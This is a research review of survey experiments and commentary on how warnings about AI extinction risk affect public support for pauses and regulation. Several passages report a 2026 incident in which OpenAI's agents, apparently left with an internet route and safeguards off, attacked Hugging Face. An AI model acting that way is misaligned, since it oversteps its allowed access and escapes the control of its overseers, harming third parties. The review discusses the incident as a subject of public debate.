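Support for a company pause was highest after the CNN and CNBC videos, at 54% in both groups. In the CNN video, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI experiments must be paused, and in the CNBC video, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued for a six-month pause, so participants had just heard an expert recommend the policy they were asked about. Some were probably persuaded, and others may have repeated what they had just heard. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for shutting AI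 development down, raised estimates of extinction the most, by 11 points on average, but its readers were not the most supportive of a pause. The most frightening message may therefore not be the one that wins the most support for a particular policy.

Live events allow more time for argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to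 56.9%.

| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. They had the most to learn but also the least chance to have heard objections, so the table can't show whether their new estimates were better. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

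The averages are also approximate, because people chose from seven ranges rather than giving a number. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that warns of human extinction from AI. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left unconvinced, the remaining answers would exaggerate the talk's effect. Soares was also assessing the effect of his own talk. Most importantly for governance, the survey had no question about regulation, and a person can consider reducing extinction risk a global priority but still oppose every proposed law.

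*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* used a larger sample, but its design has the same main problem. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a story about AI risk, and concern rose whichever story they read. One unusually good story is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from asking people about their concern twice.

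### Experiments with a control group

Early experiments on AI messages found very small effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave some Americans a single sentence about AI's dangers, including that it "could spell the end of humanity", and others a sentence about its benefits. Support for developing AI was 55% among people given the warning, 59% among those told about the benefits and 58% among those given neither. A single sentence may have had little effect because people have heard about killer robots all their lives.

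In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested the effect of mock news articles in a survey of 3,165 Americans, matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. The control group read only a short definition of AI. Two other groups also read an article of just over 400 words, which was positive for one group and negative for the other. The positive article described better diagnoses, safer streets and personalised teaching. The negative one covered the same subjects but warned of errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. The table shows how much each group's average answers differed from the control group's on seven-point scales.

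| Question | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care and other areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation of AI | No significant fall | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The negative article raised support for regulation by 0.21 points, less than a third as much as it lowered support for AI. That rise is equivalent to about one reader in five moving up by a single point. One likely reason for the small increase is that so many Americans already want regulation, which leaves little room for a rise.

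The positive article made people more favourable to AI without significantly reducing their support for regulating it. Readers apparently saw no conflict between wanting the benefits of AI and wanting the government to supervise it. The result may depend on the subject, since in an experiment on AI's environmental effects, positive messages did lower support for regulation and negative ones raised it.

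Two details of the Georgia State experiment call for some caution. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people and the article groups had 829 and 877, so the groups may have differed in how attentive they were as well as in what they read. The researchers also report identical figures for support for developing AI and for whether its benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a misprint.

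The negative article was about ordinary failures of AI rather than extinction, so it can't show what effect the warnings of September 2026 would have. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have directly compared warnings about ordinary failures with warnings about extinction.

People's reactions may depend on how much they already know. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which messages about AI replacing workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. The Harvard audience, by contrast, fits campaigners' common assumption that the least informed people are the easiest to persuade.

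### Fear, hope and the belief that rules can work

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student tested whether the tone of an article about AI catastrophe affects readers. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version described promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

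The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. In the control group, 2% gave extinction from AI the highest of seven risk ratings, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about six people and 27 people.

The results for regulation were different. The student asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than roughly 0.23 standard deviations. The evidence that a hopeful article raises support the most is therefore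 weak, but there is good evidence that an article can raise support without being terrifying.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, a theory of fear appeals she published in 1992, may explain the pattern. According to Witte, people ignore a warning unless they think the threat is serious and could affect them. If they do think so, they become afraid and consider whether anything would work against the threat and whether they are able to do it. Those who believe both try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

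An article warning that AI may kill everyone within ten years can convince and frighten readers without leading them to support governance. If it also explains that inspectors could test each new system before its release, readers have a policy to support. If it describes only the danger, they may later decide that the scientist giving the warning wants attention, and dismiss it. A survey taken right after they read the article would miss this change, because they would still rate the risk highly.

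The Oxford results partly fit this theory. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, so the hopeful article did not work by calming them. It seems to have made up for producing less fear by persuading people that regulation would be effective. Readers also found it more credible than the fearful one. But the student randomly assigned the articles, not readers' beliefs, so people who already thought well of government may have been more willing both to call regulation effective and to support it.

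Other evidence supports this. In the AIMS survey, people who scored higher on a combined measure of trust in government and belief in its power to regulate were more supportive of limits, after controlling for trust in companies and AI. In the Observatory's pause study, support was highest after the videos that named a specific remedy. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on language, recommends moving from stories of inevitable harm to explanations of how people can design AI for the public good. The institute based this advice on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 American adults, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*. However, the advice is mainly about bias and fairness, and a message that works for those may not work for extinction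 risk.

The theory fits support for a pause less well. In the Oxford experiment, the fearful article raised support for a six-month pause the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure, because readers who have just learned that researchers are making progress on safety have less reason to support one. An article that helps a campaign for an agency could therefore hurt a campaign for a pause.

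Witte's theory also concerns actions that take some effort, such as giving up smoking. Someone who thinks regulation is hopeless can still tell a pollster she supports it, so the theory may be a better guide to who will write to a senator than to who will express support in a poll. In the Oxford experiment, the fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risk or bring it up in conversation, but nobody checked whether they did.

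Frightening messages that offer no remedy do not necessarily backfire. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of fear appeals on many subjects, with about 27,000 people in total. The messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. They worked better when they told people what to do, but they also worked without such advice. Most were about health, where people can usually protect themselves. Individuals have no comparable protection against a hostile AI, and most Americans doubt that the government will control the technology, so belief in a remedy may matter more for AI.

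### Who delivers the warning

The AI experiments above mostly tested the content of messages. In real coverage, the speaker varies too, and people who change their minds after hearing Geoffrey Hinton may be responding to his argument, his Nobel Prize or both. Researchers can separate these effects by giving randomly chosen groups the same words from different speakers. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind in a representative American survey. It varies both the content and the source of messages about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models. Mitts and Raviv preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plans in advance so that readers could check whether the analysis changed afterwards. The abstract describes the design but reports no results.

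In the experiment on AI's environmental effects, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. But both are fairly neutral messengers, unlike the people who have dominated news about AI risk.

In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI with dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial up or down to show how convincing they find each moment. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the first round's script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public, and the firm rewrote the script.

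The first script's persuasiveness depended entirely on the listener's opinion of three rich men. An event gives people something to judge for themselves, although they still have to trust whoever describes it. This matters for governance because a law usually needs votes from both parties, and a warning that persuades only one could make the other more suspicious.

Engagious also found that people supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophic AI risks. One of the policies would give citizens a say over data centres, which someone could easily want without ever having thought about extinction. In the AIMS survey, by contrast, perceived risk was the best predictor of support, but its questions were about slowing AI down and banning its most advanced forms, which are much harder to support without believing in a serious danger. Coverage of catastrophic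 risk may therefore be important for winning support for drastic measures but unnecessary for popular ones.

Messages that win agreement may also reduce enthusiasm. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political narratives about AI and jobs in several countries. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences but made them less likely to mobilise politically. The narratives would have looked successful if the experiment had measured only preferences.

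### One message and months of coverage

The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long its effects lasted, but cites earlier research that it says shows about half of such effects tend to persist. Research on other subjects has had mixed results. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read newspaper opinion pieces, and found that the pieces still affected readers' views on the policies in question a month later. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and where television advertisements ran during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. The advertisements had strong effects on voters, but these mostly disappeared within a couple of weeks.

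An article about AI risk is more like an opinion piece than an advertisement because it gives reasons that a reader can remember, so there is some reason to expect its effect to last. But participants in the opinion-piece study answered questions about policies that were not dominating the news, whereas someone who read an article about AI in September 2026 would have seen several others by the end of the week.

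As with *The Day After Tomorrow*, even a lasting effect on the audience may barely show in national figures. Suppose an article raises support for a pause by 15 points among its readers, a fifth of adults read something similar, and half the increase remains when they are polled. National support would rise by 1.5 points, which a poll of 1,000 people would probably not detect. This may partly explain why Trippenbach and colleagues see little sign that three years of prominent warnings mobilised the public, even though the warnings shift people's views in studies.

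Repeated coverage could strengthen the effect, since a reader who dismisses the first warning may take the fifth more seriously. The effect could also fade as people tune out warnings they hear often. No experiment described here tested more than one exposure, so these studies don't show which is more likely.

Real coverage also includes rebuttals to the warnings. In one month, the same person might hear a researcher predict extinction, a columnist call it marketing and the president call it a hoax. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested a similar situation in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read one of two articles that framed a campaign finance law in opposite ways, and some then discussed it in groups. The article's effect survived discussion when everyone in the group had read the same one, but disappeared when the group included readers of both. Most AI experiments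 don't include that kind of mixed discussion, and the Georgia State researchers themselves call for tests that present both sides together.

The Observatory's two rounds allow a rough comparison between the effects of a single item and ordinary coverage. Before seeing anything, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. In April 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause, 12.3% did. The Existential Risk Observatory reports this as growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%, or about five percentage points. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because only the first included Dutch participants. After a few minutes of compulsory reading or viewing, an average of 40% of people added AI to their list or moved it up. By comparison, four months of news, which people were free to ignore, seems to have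 brought AI to mind for about one person in 20.

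## Do warnings of extinction work better or worse than warnings about present harms?

When Americans have to choose in a survey, they find messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction. Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people take present harms less seriously, though many critics fear it does. The main evidence for both findings dates from 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the wave of warnings in September 2026.

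### What critics mean by distraction

The distraction hypothesis became prominent in 2023, after the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive, and their comparison of such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand".

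Four AI researchers explained how the distraction might work in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, also from 2023. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a danger that everyone is discussing can crowd out others. Jecker (2024) made a similar argument in a journal of medical ethics, blaming existential risk's power to grab headlines.

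The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms returned in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She pointed out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had issued their warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. On the same day, the science writer Philip Ball published *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He wants urgent laws against dangers such as fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks claims about existential threats may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not.

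Ball also thinks talk of doom leads people to blame the AI instead of the company that was supposed to contain it. Many journalists reported that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had "gone rogue". But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he cites, pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She thinks OpenAI's security was poor and that its staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

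Warnings of extinction might draw attention away from present harms in two ways. They might make readers worry less about fraud, for example, which a survey experiment can test. Or they might leave readers as worried about fraud as before but lead newspapers and legislatures to neglect it, because space and time are limited. Testing that second possibility requires evidence about what newspapers and legislatures do, which a survey experiment on readers can't provide.

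The philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature*'s editors ignored a basic rule of safety, which he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make seals fail in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests the highest acceptable risk might be about one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. By that standard, *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be almost certain the worried experts were wrong.

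One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reason not to dismiss the warnings, but it doesn't settle how much coverage a newspaper should give each kind of risk. Price wants people to work on immediate and long-term risks together, which would be harder if attention to one crowded out the other.

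### Does talk of doom help AI companies?

*Nature*'s editors claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Ball similarly suggests that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. Lennard adds that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

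Lennard also notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. That fall doesn't support the idea that frightening the public raises a company's value, though a few days of trading can't show the long-term effect on investment.

Neither Lennard's argument nor Ball's depends on executives lying. Lennard sets aside what the executives believe, and Ball thinks the Anthropic researchers Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger acted in good faith. The sincerity of a warning doesn't determine whether it distracts people.

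In the Oxford experiment, articles about catastrophic AI raised support for a federal regulator, which fits poorly with the claim that talk of doom weakens the case for regulation. Writers in the press also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and "regulate aggressively".

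A more plausible charge is that companies steer regulators towards rules that cost them little. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that corporate labs publish reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A law about machines that don't exist yet might cost a company nothing this year, while a limit on data centres would affect it immediately. But some measures against catastrophe, such as pausing training or waiting for an independent inspector, would also cost companies money now. So whether warnings of extinction help the industry depends largely on which measures the speaker asks for.

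### An experiment with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract readers from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

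Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risk, another about present harms, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between groups would come from the subject rather than the writing.

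Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and they adjusted the p-values because a study that tests so many will find some differences by chance.

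| Rating | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
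| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risk more believable. Its average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 28 readers in 100 moving up by one point. Most ratings of present harms rose slightly or hardly changed.

One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce this drop, although it was larger and asked people to rate every statement about present harms rather than one chosen at random. But it recruited only Americans, so it is a weaker check on how the Britons in the second study reacted.

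The third study was also precise enough to rule out a large distraction effect among its participants. Its p-values imply 95% intervals that go no lower than about −0.2 for any of the three ten-point ratings of present harms. So if extinction headlines made these Americans take present harms less seriously, the immediate effect was probably less than 0.2 points.

People considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they took the question literally, because human extinction would have a larger impact than any present harm. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded serious, or found it hard to imagine an extinction they didn't expect. Either way, the ratings may be a poor guide to how people would weigh a small chance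 of extinction against a near-certain increase in fraud.

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the study, as the title of the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* suggests. If worries reinforce each other, a warning about extinction should also raise concern about present harms. The first study found such a rise, but the corresponding increases in the third could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the headlines had little effect on worries about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

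### Editors and legislators have to choose

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether one danger displaces another in readers' judgements. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could give both extinction and bias nine out of ten. But much of the critics' argument is about hearings and front pages, where time and space are limited. A senator who holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same hour for voice-cloning scams.

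Government actions in 2023 give mixed evidence on which warnings work better. At the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unexpected advances or loss of control, and only one with AI's effects on society. The British government might have chosen the first three subjects because they need international agreement, rather than because it had overlooked bias. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities.

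Counts of news coverage up to October 2024 found far more articles about societal harms than about existential risk, but they can't show how many articles on fraud or bias editors would have run without the extinction coverage. A better test would adapt the method of King, Schneer and White. If some outlets ran articles on extinction in randomly chosen weeks, researchers could check whether those outlets ran fewer articles on other AI harms in those weeks. An experiment with legislators would be harder to arrange, but researchers could at least compare hearing schedules before and after September 2026.

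The experiments also can't show the effect of seeing such headlines for weeks, as people did in September 2026. That exposure might gradually have stopped some people from clicking on anything else about AI. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test Ball's claim about blame either. Researchers could test it by describing the Hugging Face attack to one group as the work of a rogue AI and to another as a security failure at OpenAI, then asking both groups who should be liable.

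### Seismic's test of 18 messages

Even if warnings of extinction don't distract people, other messages may win more support. The Seismic Foundation, the campaign group behind the five-country survey, tested this on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the full account of the test, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should stop leading with existential risk.

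They wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could but varied the tactic. For instance, some stated a risk, while others appealed to a consensus or told a very short story.

Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times and saw each message about three times on average. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from calling everything very important, as they often do when they rate items one by one.

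Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children came second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while respondents more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

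The ranking of the messages is clearer than the size of the gaps between their scores, which Trippenbach and colleagues hardly discuss. MaxDiff scores are also relative. A message scores zero if people pick it as best about as often as they pick it as worst, so a negative score means only that it did worse than the other messages. Carol, the office manager at the plumbing firm, might be alarmed by all four messages on her screen and willing to sign a petition about any of them, but she still has to call one the least compelling. If she always picks the extinction message, it will get the lowest possible score from her.

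The test also did not measure whether anyone took action. Its stated aim was to find the messages most likely to persuade people to, for instance, sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only chose between sentences. Seismic's own focus groups and the experiment by Battiston and colleagues both give reason to doubt that worries about jobs lead to political action.

With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also change a theme's average. Without the message about an AI therapist, for example, mental health would have averaged zero instead of below zero. Different messages about extinction might have done better, especially if they had described a specific event. The result for children is less likely to depend on the choice of messages, because all three did about equally well.

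Averages can also hide a small group of people who respond strongly to a message, and a campaign may need that group more than mild approval from everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved many people in the AI safety community to act, but consider such people unusual. A message about extinction that most people find unconvincing could still build a movement if one listener in 200 changes career after hearing it.

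### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations for why warnings of existential risk perform poorly. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they defend their self-esteem and worldview. On this account, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention but then makes people defensive, so they reject its message.

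A 2010 review by Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments on the theory and found a correlation of .35 between reminders of death and the reactions the theory predicts. But *Many Labs 4* (2022), by Richard Klein and colleagues, failed to replicate one of the theory's classic results with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories. Participants wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject, then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. In the original 1994 experiment, thinking about death had increased people's preference for the writer who praised the country. The replication found no such effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers.

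Defenders of terror management theory replied that the analysis included laboratories with too few participants and that an effect appeared when they applied stricter rules. Another team then analysed the data in many reasonable ways and found evidence against an effect in most of them. This makes the theory a weak basis for advising campaigners, though it doesn't disprove all of it, since the replication tested loyalty to one's country rather than avoidance of frightening messages.

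Seismic's own results also fit the explanation badly. Weapons of mass destruction are an obvious reminder of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality and mental health. The paper's main example of a story that engages the public, the suicide of Adam Raine, is also about a death. If people reject warnings that remind them of their mortality, it is hard to explain why headlines about extinction made participants in the Zurich experiments consider the danger more credible.

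The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. After a year, it can complete eight-hour tasks. Someone who expects the same seven-hour gain each year would predict 22-hour tasks after three years, while continued doubling would produce 512-hour ones. This mistake could make a rapid AI takeover seem unrealistic. But losing jobs to AI depends on the same progress, so the mistake should make people complacent about that too, yet jobs was the most successful theme.

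Third, people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation fits the success of messages about jobs and children better than the other two do, but not perfectly. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to those messages, though many of them must have retired. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that they were thinking of their grandchildren. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about mental illness, which far more people have experienced. The original research on this effect found that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, which doesn't show that they will sign a petition about it.

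A simpler explanation is that many people consider extinction unlikely. Participants in the Zurich experiments rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, and most American voters in The Argument's 2026 poll did not call extinction from AI likely. People can find an improbable danger less compelling than a probable one without any psychological defence against death. If this is right, evidence that loss of control could happen should help more than avoiding the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that they have no direct evidence that their three mechanisms apply to AI.

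Their employers also have a stake in the conclusion. Two of the four work for Seismic and one for Blue State, a campaign agency. The fourth works for a policy organisation that publicises the paper in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. All of them want governments to reduce AI risk, including the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction messages look bad. But Seismic had already used its June survey to argue for campaigns about everyday concerns, so a different result would have been awkward. The messages and methods are published, so another group can repeat the test.

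### From jobs to loss of control

If campaigners who worry mainly about extinction talk about jobs, they may win support for laws that wouldn't prevent it. An office worker might join a campaign because she fears that scheduling software will replace her. A tax on companies that automate office work would satisfy her, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a system that its engineers can't control.

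Trippenbach and colleagues answer that laws against everyday harms can create institutions that also help prevent catastrophes. To stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, a legislature might require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. These measures could later apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single political cause. Brauner and Chan's 2023 Time article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, had argued that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. The Noema essay similarly argues that flawed AI in a nuclear weapons system could kill millions without being superintelligent.

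Institutions set up to deal with present harms can also help with extinction risks, but their tests are less useful for that purpose. An inspector who checks how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager will learn almost nothing about whether a model can copy itself to another computer. But if the law already lets her delay a release, the legislature only has to add a new test, which is easier than creating an inspectorate during a crisis.

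It also depends on which everyday harm people are angry about. Concern about chatbots and children leads fairly naturally to safety testing, while concern about jobs leads more naturally to retraining, taxes or benefits. So the theme that did best in Seismic's test may be the less useful one for preventing loss of control.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the spillover isn't automatic. Campaigns could win only age limits for chatbots or other symbolic measures that calm the public without giving a regulator any real power. Companies could also dismiss the campaigns as a moral panic. To avoid this, Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs systematic oversight. Campaigners could lose some support that way, because a parent who wants safer chatbots may not want to join a campaign about the survival of humanity.

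### Would the results be the same after 2026?

When Seismic ran its test, the public had heard many warnings about AI escaping control but had few real incidents to connect them with. Interest seemed to be fading the following spring, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) said that people had started using AI to plan children's parties and had "moved on".

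That description was out of date within six months. O'Connell quotes a September *New York Times* headline about how humans were supposed to process the possibility that AI could end humanity. By then, the real newspaper was printing headlines much like the imitations that Hoes and Gilardi had shown participants two years earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning had spread when so many others had not. People who had ignored the subject were now at least looking at it, though that doesn't mean warnings about extinction had become more persuasive than warnings about jobs.

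The Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a real example of AI agents causing serious trouble without being told to. If extinction was a weak message because it seemed abstract, a message based on the attack should do better than the ones Seismic tested. The rewritten Engagious script used the attack for much the same reason.

However, the attack is a precedent for hacking and loss of control, not for human extinction. In ABC News' October poll, far more Americans still saw a high risk of hacking or job losses than of extinction. That poll measured perceived risk rather than how compelling a message is, but it gives little reason to expect that an extinction message would now win Seismic's test.

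People also disagree about what kind of warning the attack supports. If Mitchell is right, it was an ordinary computer security failure at an existing company, which makes it a present harm. Someone worried about extinction concludes from the same attack that capable systems will break out when their makers are careless. A campaigner can describe the attack accurately without choosing between these interpretations, and can ask for independent checks on how companies contain their models in either case.

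Repeating Seismic's test with the original 18 messages would show how much has changed. Because MaxDiff scores are relative, adding a strong message about Hugging Face would lower the other messages' scores even if opinions had stayed the same. Researchers could test that message separately and let respondents sign a real petition afterwards.

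## Does public concern turn into policy?

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Some states had passed such laws a year earlier, when few voters were paying attention. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, many candidates campaigned against the AI industry and won, although they talked more about data centres than about AI escaping human control.

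### When governments follow opinion

The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed earlier research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and concluded that opinion substantially affects policy, even after researchers account for interest groups and political elites, and that the effect is stronger on salient issues. Twenty years earlier, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro had compared American opinion and policy between 1935 and 1979. They found that policy often moved in the same direction as opinion, especially after large, lasting shifts in opinion on salient issues.

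The salience of an issue can matter more to a politician than the size of the majority behind it. Suppose a million people vote in a senator's state, and 700,000 of them want compulsory safety tests for AI while 200,000 oppose them. If one in 100 on each side would change their vote over the issue, supporting the tests gains her 7,000 votes and loses her 2,000. An industry group could wipe out that net gain of 5,000 with advertisements about her record on crime. If one in ten would, her net gain is 50,000 votes and she has much less to fear from the advertisements.

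Christopher Wlezien, another political scientist, has argued that the usual survey question about the country's most important problem confuses how much an issue matters to people with whether they see it as a problem at the moment. A voter might consider control of AI vital but name something else because no AI system has caused a disaster lately. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Wlezien also found that public demand for more government spending tends to fall after spending rises. If AI regulation works the same way, a weak law could reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

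The evidence that governments follow opinion depends partly on which issues researchers choose. In *Democracy's Denominator*, Barabas (2016) started with hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, rather than the subjects of polls, and found that opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did. Trippenbach and colleagues cite him for the claim that elites decide policy when an issue has low salience. But *Democracy's Denominator* reports an even worse match between opinion and policy on prominent issues, which weakens the case that publicity alone will produce laws. One possible reason is that an issue often becomes prominent because the parties are fighting over it, and each can block the other.

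Barabas also points out that pollsters often don't ask about the options legislators are considering. In AI policy, for example, one of the main disputes in Washington is whether a federal law should override state laws (pre-emption). A voter who tells a pollster she wants more regulation could be on either side of that dispute.

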